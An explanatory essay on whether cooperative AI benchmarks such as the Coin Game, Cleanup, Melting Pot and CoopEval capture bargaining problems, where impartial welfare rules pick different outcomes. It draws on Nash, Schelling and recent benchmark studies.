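# Do cooperative AI benchmarks measure cooperation when they lack bargaining structure?

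## What is the difference between a social dilemma and a bargaining problem?

Cooperative AI research studies how AI systems can work with one another, and with people, to get results that everyone involved prefers to acting alone. Researchers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard tasks with fixed scoring rules for comparing systems. For cooperation, the tasks are often small games from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, which is a social dilemma because each player gains by defecting, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. It is clear which outcome is the cooperative one, and the difficulty is resisting the temptation to defect.

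In many real conflicts, the difficulty is instead agreeing on one of several deals, each of which would leave both sides better off than no deal. Game theorists call this a bargaining problem. For example, an employer and a union may both want a contract and both stand to lose from a strike, but want different contracts. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes two people who could "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way", and gives wage negotiations and trade between two nations as examples. A benchmark built from social dilemmas may or may not show how a system handles such conflicts.

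### Two payoff tables

Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, set two games side by side. In both, the players choose at the same time and without talking. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row, the second that of the player who chooses the column. Here is the prisoner's dilemma:

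| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The other game is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, also called Battle of the Sexes. Two people want to go to a concert together. The row player would rather hear Bach, the column player would rather hear Stravinsky, and an evening apart is worth nothing to either.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
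|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma there is only one. Whatever the column player does, the row player gets one unit more by defecting (0 instead of −1, or −2 instead of −3), and the same holds the other way round, so both defect and get −2. (If the same players meet again and again, many more equilibria appear, permanent cooperation among them.)

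An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no player can do better without another doing worse. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because both players would do better under mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal, and so are the two outcomes in which one player defects and the other cooperates, because any change from those two would leave the defector worse off. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out mutual defection but doesn't rank the other three outcomes.

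In the concert game, by contrast, both matched outcomes are equilibria and both are Pareto-optimal. Neither player is tempted to deviate from them. If the row player is going to hear Bach, for example, the column player gets 1 by coming along and 0 by going alone to Stravinsky. But the players need to agree on which equilibrium to play, and they prefer different ones. This makes the game a bargaining problem, defined as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each player randomises independently. The row player picks Bach with probability 2/3 and the column player with probability 1/3, so they miss each other 5/9 of the time. Their average payoffs are 1.33 and 0.67 respectively, which is worse for both than attending either concert together.

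The last part of the description is the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs the players get if they fail to agree. In the concert game it is (0, 0), and in the prisoner's dilemma the natural choice is mutual defection, (−2, −2). Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that any single party can bring about disagreement by refusing, while every other outcome needs everyone's consent.

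### Four rules for choosing an outcome

Two players who want a principled way to choose among mutually beneficial outcomes need a welfare function, which is a rule that ranks outcomes for the group. Four welfare functions are common in this literature, and three of them use the players' gains, meaning their payoffs minus their disagreement payoffs.

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the payoffs. The egalitarian rule maximises the gain of whichever player gains less. The Nash rule maximises the product of the two gains, which is larger when the total is large and smaller when one side gets very little. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small goods without money. At the solution, Bill gives Jack, among other things, a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Including the ball lowers the total gain from 18 to 17, but it changes Bill's gain from 14 to 12 and Jack's from 4 to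 5, so the product rises from 56 to 60. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, from *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975), picks the Pareto-optimal outcome at which each player gets the same fraction of the most that player could gain from any acceptable agreement.

To apply these to the concert game, suppose the players can also agree on a lottery in which both go to Bach with probability p and both go to Stravinsky otherwise. The row player's expected payoff is then 2 + 2p, and the column player's is 2 − p.

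- The sum is 4 + p, which is largest at p = 1. The utilitarian rule selects Bach every time, (4, 1).
- The smaller payoff is always the column player's 2 − p, which is largest at p = 0. The egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky every time, (2, 2).
- The product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p², which is largest at p = ½. The Nash rule selects an even mixture, worth (3, 1.5). At either pure outcome the product is 4; at the mixture it is 4.5.
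- The most the players could hope for is 4 and 2. Setting (2 + 2p)/4 equal to (2 − p)/2 gives p = ½ again, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also selects (3, 1.5), where each player gets three quarters of the maximum.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same rules all select mutual cooperation. It has the highest sum of payoffs (−2, against −3 when only one player cooperates and −4 for mutual defection). It also gives each player a gain of 1 over mutual defection, and no lottery over the four cells raises the smaller gain or the product of the gains above 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both players the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. Since the players' positions are interchangeable, equal fractions mean equal payoffs, so this rule selects mutual cooperation too.

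| Rule | What it looks for | Prisoner's dilemma | Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | largest sum | (−1, −1) | (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | largest gain for whoever gains less | (−1, −1) | (2, 2) |
| Nash | largest product of gains | (−1, −1) | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | equal fractions of each player's best possible gain | (−1, −1) | (3, 1.5) |

So a designer can test agents on the prisoner's dilemma without saying which of the four rules "cooperation" refers to, but has to specify one for the concert game.

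The last two rules agree only because of the particular numbers in this example. Suppose the row player has a good record collection at home and so gets 1 from an evening apart, while the column player still gets 0. The Nash rule now selects Bach three times in four, for (3.5, 1.25). Kalai-Smorodinsky gives about (3.14, 1.43), the egalitarian rule gives about (2.67, 1.67), and the utilitarian rule stays at (4, 1) because it ignores the disagreement point. All four rules now differ, although the payoffs from the concerts haven't changed. This matters to anyone who builds test environments because the disagreement point is a fallback that the designer must specify but usually leaves implicit, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates game theory into the terms of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

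Some of the rules also depend on the units in which payoffs are measured. Multiplying the column player's payoffs by three doesn't change that player's preferences, but the sum now favours Stravinsky, 8 to 7, and the egalitarian rule moves to a lottery that selects Bach four times in five. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still select the even mixture. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether it makes sense to compare payoffs between people, as utilitarians and egalitarians must assume.

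Since 1950, economists have tried to settle which bargaining rule is best by comparing the rules' properties. Nash proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions: it selects a Pareto-optimal outcome, treats interchangeable players alike, does not depend on the units of payoff, and does not change its choice when options that nobody chose are removed. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, recalls that Nash himself voiced misgivings about the last condition in 1953, and that Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that the removed options may have favoured a particular player, who then seems to deserve less. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced that condition with another: if new options appear and the other player's highest possible payoff stays the same, you should not end up worse off. The Nash rule violates this. The egalitarian rule satisfies both conditions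 but depends on the units of payoff. Kıbrıs remarks that an axiom need not be desirable in every application, which seems right, but it leaves two negotiators who prefer different rules with no neutral way to choose between them.

### When a fair coin is enough

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) sorts games with several Pareto-optimal equilibria by how much the players can disagree over which equilibrium to choose.

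In a pure coordination game, both players get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. They can still fail to match, but neither prefers one match to another, so any convention will do.

In a symmetric bargaining problem, the players care which outcome they reach, and for every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b), the pair (b, a) is also attainable. For example, suppose two players receive payoffs of (3, 2) if they both go to a Bach concert and (2, 3) if they both go to a Stravinsky concert. They can agree to follow the toss of a fair coin that both can see. Each then expects 2.5, and once the coin has landed, neither gains by ignoring the result. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules all select this arrangement. The utilitarian rule is indifferent because the payoffs sum to 5 at both concerts and at every lottery between them.

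The symmetric solution helps only if the players can coordinate on it, so both must use the same coin flip. If each player randomises privately, then in the symmetric equilibrium each chooses their favourite concert three times in five. They meet on fewer than half of the evenings, and each averages a payoff of 1.2, which is less than either would get from attending their less preferred concert together.

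A bargaining problem is asymmetric if swapping the players changes the set of available payoffs. The game with (4, 1) and (2, 2) is asymmetric because (1, 4) is not available. The players can toss a fair coin here too, which gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). But a utilitarian can object that this loses half a unit of total payoff compared with (4, 1), and an egalitarian can object that it leaves the column player with 1.5 when 2 was available. The players also have no special reason to choose even odds when their positions differ. The row player will want more weight on Bach, and the column player will want less. Choosing the lottery is therefore itself a bargaining problem, as Stastny and colleagues observed in the earlier draft.

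Sensible people might settle on the even coin flip in this table, since two respectable rules select it. When the record collection is included, those rules select different lotteries, and neither lottery has even odds.

Not every asymmetric game leaves room for a principled dispute. Stastny and colleagues give the example of two equilibria worth (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, and the column player prefers the second. But the second has a lower total, more inequality and a far worse result for the worse-off player, and no impartial rule (one that ignores who is who) would rank it above the first. A column player who insists on it is being greedy. By contrast, Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for a conflict between agents that follow different but defensible rules for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes.

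Two agents in a bargaining problem can both end up with nothing because they follow different unselfish rules, which cannot happen in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies (the principals) each train an AI agent to act for them, without consulting each other about which rule to use. The row company trains its agent to maximise the sum of the payoffs, and the column company trains its agent to look after the worse-off player. The row agent goes to Bach, the column agent goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing. If the companies swap rules, the row agent goes to Stravinsky for the column player's sake and the column agent goes to Bach for the sake of the total. Both get nothing again, even though each has given up its own side's favourite concert.

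People run into the same difficulty. *Fairness motivation in bargaining* (Birkeland and Tungodden, 2013) models two people who divide a sum of money, each with a view of what share would be fair. If the two shares add up to the whole, some agreement is always possible. If they add up to more than the whole and both people care enough about fairness, no agreement is possible, even though two purely self-interested people could have reached one. The paper also reports an experiment in which participants earned money by typing, at a randomly assigned high or low rate per word, and then bargained in pairs over their combined earnings. All 15 pairs with equal output and equal rates split the money evenly, and only one of them needed more than five rounds of offers. Of the 97 pairs who differed in output or rate, 51% settled on an unequal split, and 22 needed more than five rounds. The group of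 equal pairs was small, and pairs who bargained for longer could still reach a deal. People's views of fairness also tend to favor themselves, whereas the AI agents above follow impartial rules. Still, as the theory predicts, asymmetry gave people grounds to disagree.

Whether a test reveals normative disagreement depends on which agents are paired. Self-play means testing an agent with the partner that trained alongside it, or a language model with a copy of itself. Cross-play means testing agents from separate training runs, or different models, with one another. Two agents that learned together to go to Bach will score perfectly in self-play, but that score doesn't measure how well either would do with an agent that learned to go to Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues trained algorithms to test this and found that most of the harm from normative disagreement appeared in cross-play.

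### What would make a cooperation score valid

Psychologists have long used the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as "a theoretical quantity that cannot be directly measured". Cooperativeness is surely a construct, since researchers can't measure it directly as they can a person's height. They infer it from behaviour in chosen situations, so a poor choice of situations makes the inference unreliable.

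A benchmark has good coverage if its tasks represent all the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) advises benchmark builders to state which parts of a phenomenon they leave out and to measure its components separately. In its review of 445 language-model benchmarks, only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and nearly half of the definitions given for what was being measured were contested. For cooperation, coverage depends on whether a benchmark includes any game in which the players must choose among several good outcomes, or only games in which they must stick to the single obvious one.

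Correlation with related tests is a second kind of evidence. If two tests measure the same ability, systems that rank high on one should rank high on the other, and the rankings should agree more closely than they do with tests of a different ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this for 56 benchmarks using 53 models. Benchmarks in the same safety category often ranked the models quite differently. One well-known test of social bias, scored by accuracy, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject.

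That last finding calls for caution when comparing games. Language models are given both the prisoner's dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky as a small table of numbers, so a model that reads tables well may do well at both for that reason alone. A high correlation between the two games would mean little until someone had compared it with the correlation between either game and an ordinary test of reading tables. A low correlation would be ambiguous too, because, as Desai and colleagues point out, two tests with the same name may disagree either because one of them is bad or because they measure different and equally legitimate versions of the concept. They tested only single-exchange tasks, so their data contain no repeated games or negotiations, and the weak correlations they found among safety tests are at most a reason to check the cooperation tests too.

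Predicting behaviour outside the test probably matters most in practice, and a test can predict kinds of behaviour it does not include. An agent's rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma might predict how well it will haggle over a delivery contract with a stranger's agent, for example because patience or a grasp of the other side's interests helps with both. A researcher could find out by ranking a set of agents on the prisoner's dilemma, having them negotiate with partners they have never met, and seeing whether the ranking holds.

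## Which common benchmarks contain a conflict over how to divide the gains?

In 2021 Stastny and colleagues wrote that the environments researchers usually study have "a single cooperative outcome on which all agents can agree". In a draft from earlier that year, they had named three such environments, Gathering, Wolfpack and the Coin Game, and argued that each has a symmetric best equilibrium, so separately trained agents have no principled reason to clash. They also allowed that other dilemmas might contain several incompatible ways to cooperate.

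The claim is largely right about the three environments it names, and it fits most newer ones built on the same pattern. But it is a poor fit for Cleanup, one of the most popular environments. Melting Pot, a large suite released the same year as the claim, includes two games that are bargaining problems under any interpretation.

### Sorting the benchmarks

Checking whether a game has several Pareto-optimal equilibria is too broad a test for a bargaining problem. Suppose the same two patient players repeat the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section indefinitely. The row player defects in one round out of five, the column player always cooperates, and both switch to permanent defection if anyone breaks the pattern. The row player then averages −0.8 per round and the column player −1.4. Both do better than the −2 of mutual defection, so neither wants to break the pattern, and no other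 outcome is better for both. The row player prefers this arrangement to steady cooperation, which gives each player −1, so even the repeated prisoner's dilemma strictly meets the definition of a bargaining problem.

But no impartial rule supports the row player here. All four welfare functions still select steady cooperation, and a player who holds out for the one-in-five arrangement is just being greedy. The second question, which separates most of the benchmarks, is therefore whether impartial welfare functions disagree about which equilibrium to choose. The third and fourth are who the test partner is and what the benchmark measures. Agents that learned to play a game together may never show the conflict it contains, and a conflict that does appear may not affect the score.

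### Environments with one obvious way to share

Most of the reinforcement-learning environments are small grid worlds. Agents move around a board, collect objects worth points, and learn by trial and error to raise their own score.

In the Coin Game, two players share a 5×5 board where coins appear in their two colours. In Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, a player earns 1 point for picking up any coin and loses 2 points whenever the other player picks up a coin of the first player's colour. Taking a coin of your own colour therefore adds 1 to the combined score, while taking one of the other player's subtracts 1. The combined score is highest when each player takes only coins of their own colour, which also splits the points evenly because the players' positions are symmetric.

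Lerer and Peysakhovich deliberately simplified the problem by assuming that all cooperative policies divide the total in the same way. They noted that without this assumption, the agents would also face a coordination problem, including how to split the gains. They called that question important and left it for later work. They also defined cooperation as maximising the sum of both payoffs, which they thought was natural for symmetric games but possibly wrong for others.

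The researchers played each strategy against a copy of itself, a pure cooperator and a pure defector. They measured how well it did with its copy, how much it lost to the defector, and whether its partner earned more by cooperating than by cheating. Two pure cooperators earned 68 points each, and two selfish agents earned 2. The paper's own strategy, a version of tit-for-tat that punishes a partner for profitable cheating, earned 63 with its copy. Against a defector, it did 16 points worse than another defector would have, while a pure cooperator did 58 points worse. These are sensible measures of resisting temptation and exploitation, but none of them could detect a dispute over terms, because the game has no terms to dispute.

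*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam at the other, and two hits temporarily remove the target, leaving the apples to the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The researchers tracked how often agents fired the beam and how many wolves were present at each capture. They then sampled policies that had learned to be peaceful or aggressive, matched them with one another, and put the average scores in a two-by-two table.

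The definition behind that table rules out a principled dispute from the start. It reduces a game to four numbers, the same for either player: R if both cooperate, P if both defect, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. To count as a social dilemma, the numbers must satisfy R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and there must be some temptation to defect (T > R or P > S). These conditions force the four welfare functions to agree:

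- No cell of the table, and no lottery over the cells, has a total above 2R, so the utilitarian rule selects mutual cooperation.
- Raising the worse-off player above R would push the total above 2R, so the egalitarian rule selects it too.
- For a given total, the product of two gains is largest when they are equal, so the Nash rule does the same.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives equal payoffs whenever the players are interchangeable, and the best equal payoff is R.

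This definition is wider than the one used so far because it admits games, such as Chicken, in which defecting is better than cooperating only against a cooperator. In Leibo and colleagues' version of Chicken, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. The two pure-strategy equilibria give payoffs of (4, 1) and (1, 4). Both are Pareto-optimal, and each player prefers a different one, so Chicken is a bargaining problem. The problem is symmetric, and a shared coin toss can settle it with an expected payoff of 2.5 each.

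Gathering mostly produced prisoner's dilemmas. Depending on the rewards and the capture distance, Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken, or Stag Hunt (where the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will). The 2021 draft was thus right that impartial rules all select the same outcome in Wolfpack, although some settings have two equilibria that the wolves would rank differently.

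Harvest is harder to reduce to two choices. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), five agents pick apples in an orchard for 1,000 steps. An empty spot grows a new apple with probability 0.05 per step if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.005 if only one does, and never if none do, so picking too many apples stops regrowth. Agents can divide a sustainable harvest in many ways, and each does best with the largest share. But the total hardly depends on who eats which apple, so the utilitarian rule ranks these divisions roughly equally, while the other rules rank equal shares higher.

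Gathering, which is similar in that respect, provides some evidence for this. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had an AI coding agent repeatedly redesign the prompts and tools that a language model used to write a program controlling all the players. When the goal was the highest total in a four-player Gathering, with no requirement for equality, the resulting programs averaged 0.96 to 0.98 on an equality scale with a maximum of 1.

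### Who cleans the river?

Cleanup looks just as symmetric. Five agents share an orchard and a river, and each apple is worth 1 point to the agent that eats it. Waste builds up in the river, which slows apple growth and eventually stops it. The game starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so nobody eats until somebody cleans. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, agents lose no points for cleaning, but they can't pick apples while they are at the river.

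All five agents have the same abilities and face the same rules, but in a successful group they don't all do the same thing. Hughes and colleagues trained agents with a penalty for earning more than the others, a crude model of guilt, and found that in groups of five, two agents ended up doing most of the cleaning. A group can do well with any of the ten possible pairs of cleaners, but each agent would presumably prefer one of the six pairs that leave it in the orchard.

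Made-up payoffs for two agents illustrate the conflict. If one cleans while the other harvests, the harvester gets 6 and the cleaner gets 2 from apples picked on the side. If both clean, each gets 3, and if neither cleans, each gets 0.

| | Clean | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 3, 3 | 2, 6 |
| **Harvest** | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |

Both unequal outcomes are Pareto-optimal. They are also equilibria, because the cleaner's payoff drops from 2 to 0 if it stops cleaning, and the harvester's drops from 6 to 3 if it joins the cleaning. The table fails the condition 2R > T + S, since 6 is less than 8, so it would not count as a social dilemma under the 2017 definition. The definition that Hughes and colleagues wrote for larger groups has no such condition. It compares the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes, and the average for cooperators doesn't show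 which agents are cooperating.

Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem in general terms in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*. When a group needs someone in a poorly rewarded role, each individual would rather somebody else took it. Yaman et al. reasonably call this a social dilemma, but it is also a bargaining problem over who takes which role.

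In the example, taking turns gives each agent 4 on average with no loss in total. If walking between the river and the orchard wastes time, though, taking turns might give each agent only 3.8. A utilitarian would then keep the roles fixed, for a total of 8 instead of 7.6, and an egalitarian would rotate them. Assigning fixed roles by a coin toss at the start could satisfy both, as long as the egalitarian judges fairness by expected payoffs rather than by what the cleaner ends up with. But the agents would need a coin that they can all see.

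Gallego found this split in practice, in a ten-player Cleanup where each use of the cleaning beam costs 1 point. When the coding agent's goal was the highest total, all four runs led to programs with fixed cleaners. When the goal was the highest score for the worst-off player, three of four runs led to rotation, and in the fourth all the players switched between cleaning and eating together. Here are the averages, over two runs each, for the two language models that wrote the programs:

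| Program writer and goal | Total reward per step | Worst-off player's score | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, highest total | 3.20 | −211 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, best worst-off score | 3.16 | 290 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, highest total | 3.12 | −196 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, best worst-off score | 2.57 | 179 | 0.91 |

The two welfare functions disagree less when the players can organise a rotation well. With Gemini, the totals with and without rotation differ by about 1%, which is less than the gap between the two highest-total runs, so a utilitarian has almost no reason to object to rotating. With Sonnet, rotation reduced the total by 18%.

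These programs are not equilibria, because a single program ran all ten players and none of them could refuse its role. A cleaner that scored −211 could have scored about zero by standing still, so no self-interested agent would accept that role without compensation. The experiment does show that "play Cleanup cooperatively" means different things under different welfare functions, which isn't true of Gathering. The direct test for normative disagreement would be to mix players running a fixed-role program with players running a rotating one, which Gallego did not do.

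Compensating the agent that cleans can resolve the conflict, and at least one learning algorithm has produced agents that do this. In a two-agent version of Cleanup in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023), the agent that ate the apples kept passing part of its reward to the agent that cleaned, and the division of labour stayed stable. With two other algorithms, the agents shared hardly any reward and never settled into roles. Even with compensation, the agents have to settle how much reward to transfer, and agents trained in separate runs might well have learned different amounts.

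*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, in teams of five, on a version of Cleanup with hidden rules about which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. The agents couldn't talk to one another, but they played the same map five times and kept notes between rounds. The researchers measured how widely each team shared the work using an effective number of cleaners, which is 5 if everyone cleans equally and 1 if one agent does everything. (If one agent does 60% of the cleaning and the other four do 10% each, it is 2.5.) The number fell from round to round for nearly every model. One agent wrote in its notes: "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

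One team in the same study combined five different models. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and did a growing share of it, while two of the others almost stopped. Claude's reward fell far below what it had earned in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. Yet the team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. A benchmark that reported only the total would rank this among the best results without showing that the division favored the agents that did the least cleaning.

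Guo and colleagues treat this as free-riding, and it may be no more than that. It may also have been a bargaining failure, depending on what would have happened if Claude had stopped cleaning. If the others would have stepped in, Claude gave in too early in a contest over roles. If the river would have clogged, cleaning may have been Claude's best reply to four partners who would not clean, as in the bottom-left cell of the made-up table. The experiment used only three maps and doesn't distinguish between these cases.

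### The suites

Melting Pot is a collection of grid-world games with a fixed procedure for testing agents on partners they didn't train with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes the benchmark's version of Chicken, using the traditional names "hawk" for defecting and "dove" for cooperating. In one scenario, a single tested agent joins seven partners trained to play dove. In another, five tested agents meet three that specialise in hawk. Other scenarios use conditional cooperators, which start to defect on everyone once another player defects on them.

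These are proper tests with strangers, but the agents don't have to agree on anything. An agent can do well by recognising its partner's type and playing the opposite, hawk against a confirmed dove and dove against a confirmed hawk. This skill is useful in bargaining, but it also amounts to exploiting the weak and yielding to the stubborn. Melting Pot also has a Bach or Stravinsky game, which is the clearest exception to the 2021 claim. Impartial rules can select different outcomes in that game only if the two players' payoffs are not mirrored.

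SocialJax (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster suite derived mainly from Melting Pot, leaves out both of these games. Its nine environments are the Coin Game, three orchards of the Harvest type, Cleanup, a prisoner's dilemma in which agents gather "cooperate" or "defect" tokens before they meet, and one game each about mining ore together, eating mushrooms that feed others, and giving away tokens that grow in value. In its version of Cleanup, no apples grow until at least three agents cooperate.

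Besides total reward, SocialJax counts one cooperative act per environment, such as collecting coins of one's own colour or cleaning river tiles. The count for Cleanup is the same whether one agent does all the cleaning or every agent shares it. It also doesn't track the group's reward very closely. Agents that received a common reward cleaned about as many tiles as agents that shared only part of their rewards (110 against 107), but collected little more than half as much reward (970 against 1,780). SocialJax also uses one neural network to run every agent for the main training curves of its standard learning algorithm. Guo and colleagues note that separate networks are slower to train but keep agents from converging on uniform conventions. With a shared network, agents can't start with different conventions about who should clean.

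### Tests written for language models

Several benchmarks for language models present the same games in text. In GovSim, groups of models manage a shared resource, which they often use up. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 Concordia contest as a test of language-based social dilemmas, but the contest also had haggling scenarios. Haggling over a price is a dispute over how to divide the gains, so a benchmark's label is not enough to classify it.

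CoopEval pairs six models in every combination on four dilemmas, with and without mechanisms such as repetition or binding contracts. None of the four has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in a single round. The mechanisms create such equilibria, and in the Trust Game they also create some room for disagreement over how to divide the gains. In that game, an investor and a partner get 10 each if the investor trusts and the partner shares, 0 and 20 if the investor trusts and the partner keeps everything, and 4 each if neither cooperates. When the game repeats, the egalitarian and Nash rules both select (10, 10). Under the utilitarian rule, sharing and keeping everything tie, because the total is 20 either way. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects (8, 12), which lets the partner keep everything one round in five, because the partner could gain up to 12 from an agreement both would accept and the investor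 only up to 6.

### The classification

| Benchmark | Several Pareto-optimal equilibria? | Do impartial rules disagree? | Test partner | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | Only through repeated play | No | Copies, pure cooperators, pure defectors | Points with a copy, losses to a defector, partner's incentive to cooperate |
| Gathering | Only through repeated play | No | Agents from the same or other training conditions | Points, use of the beam |
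| Wolfpack | Yes, in settings that amount to Chicken | No | Agents from the same or other training conditions | Points, wolves per capture |
| Harvest | Yes, different shares of the apples | No | Agents trained together | Total, equality, how long apples last |
| Cleanup | Yes, different cleaners, if cleaning isn't too costly | Yes, if rotating roles lowers the total | Agents trained together | Total, equality, timing of rewards, waste cleaned |
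| Melting Pot: Chicken | Yes | No | Unfamiliar agents with set habits | Success with new partners |
| Melting Pot: Bach or Stravinsky | Yes | Only if the payoffs are not mirrored | Unfamiliar agents | Success with new partners |
| SocialJax | Yes, at least in Harvest and Cleanup | Possibly in Cleanup | Agents trained together, often one shared network | Total, one cooperative act per game |
| OpenSocialJax | Yes, as in Harvest and Cleanup | Possibly in Cleanup | Copies, plus one mixed team | Reward per agent, spread of cleaning, orchard lifetime, inequality |
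| CoopEval | Not in a single round; yes with mechanisms | Slightly, in the Trust Game | Every pairing of six models | Average payoffs, before and after simulated selection |

Most environments in the table have more than one cooperative outcome, so the claim that they have only one is false if read strictly. It holds up much better if it means that impartial rules for dividing the gains select the same outcome. Such rules clearly select different outcomes only in Cleanup and its descendants, and differ marginally in one of CoopEval's four games. The environments with the most room for normative disagreement also mostly use teams of agents trained together or copies of one model, which are the least likely to disagree.

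The newest suite, OpenSocialJax, has not changed this. It draws its Cleanup tool rules from 57,657,600 possible sets, but every set applies equally to all five agents. What the agents have to learn about the world varies from set to set, but their interests conflict in the same way.

### Why simple dilemmas became the standard

The prisoner's dilemma is a common benchmark in large part because of its history. Economists, biologists and psychologists had studied it for decades before anyone tested neural networks on it. Tewolde and colleagues trace the testing of AI agents on such games back to the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod's explanation of why tit-for-tat did well gave later researchers a definition of success, and Lerer and Peysakhovich took their three measures directly from it.

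Leibo and colleagues used Gathering to study what behaviour emerges when self-interested learners share a world, for instance whether scarcity makes them aggressive. It is well suited to that purpose. Others only later used it as a benchmark of cooperative ability.

Cooperation is also easier to score when everyone agrees on what it is, because a researcher can count it in coins, tiles or beam shots. With a bargaining problem, the designer must choose a welfare function or report several. Even without a bargaining problem, Hughes and colleagues thought no single number could describe a group with mixed interests, and they reported total, equality, sustainability and contributions separately. Each of these measures can mislead on its own. In one of Gallego's comparison runs, every agent cleaned and none ate, which gave a perfect equality score of 1.00 and a total of −2.87 per step.

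Training time only partly explains which benchmarks contain a conflict over how to divide the gains. A billion steps of the Coin Game took about 150 or 1,300 hours on Melting Pot, depending on the software, and under 3 hours on the same machine with Guo and colleagues' SocialJax. SocialJax is faster because it runs thousands of copies of a game in parallel on a graphics processor, and this speedup doesn't depend on the payoffs. It already includes an arena where agents collect tokens, meet, and receive payoffs from a two-by-two table. Replacing the prisoner's dilemma in that table with an asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game would only require changing a few numbers.

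## Is agreeing on terms a different ability from keeping an agreement?

Changing the numbers in a payoff table is useful only if the new game requires something that the old one doesn't. The prisoner's dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky pose different problems, but the same traits, such as patience, might help with both. Economists, political scientists and lawyers argued over how the two problems are related long before anyone built a benchmark. Part of their theory implies that patience helps players keep an agreement but can make it harder for them to reach one.

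### Tying your own hands

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied situations where "more for one means less for the other", rather than the search for mutually profitable changes. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to the only interested buyer, and the owner would sell for $16,000 if there were no better offer. Both prefer any price in between to no sale. At any such price, at least one of them would accept a worse price rather than lose the sale, and both know it, but each will concede only if they believe the other won't.

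Schelling's solution is for one side to limit its own choices. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 for the house or forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth. A seller who sees the bet can only take $16,000 or keep the house. But if the seller has already made a similar bet on getting at least $19,000, there is no sale, although both wanted one.

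Keeping a deal involves a different kind of commitment. Schelling argued that people need promises whenever an agreement leaves an incentive to cheat. A kidnapper may want to release a victim who is willing to promise not to go to the police, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. Both sides want this commitment to work, whereas the buyer's commitment in the house sale works only if the seller can't undo it.

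Schelling drew both situations as small games. In the first, two agreements are possible and each favours a different player. Whoever commits first gets the agreement they prefer, but if both commit, both get nothing. The second game has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. Going first doesn't help, because the other player can still cheat. If the players move at the same time, both need to make enforceable promises. An agent that is good at binding itself would help its partner in the second game, but in the first it would either take the better deal or deadlock with an equally skilled partner.

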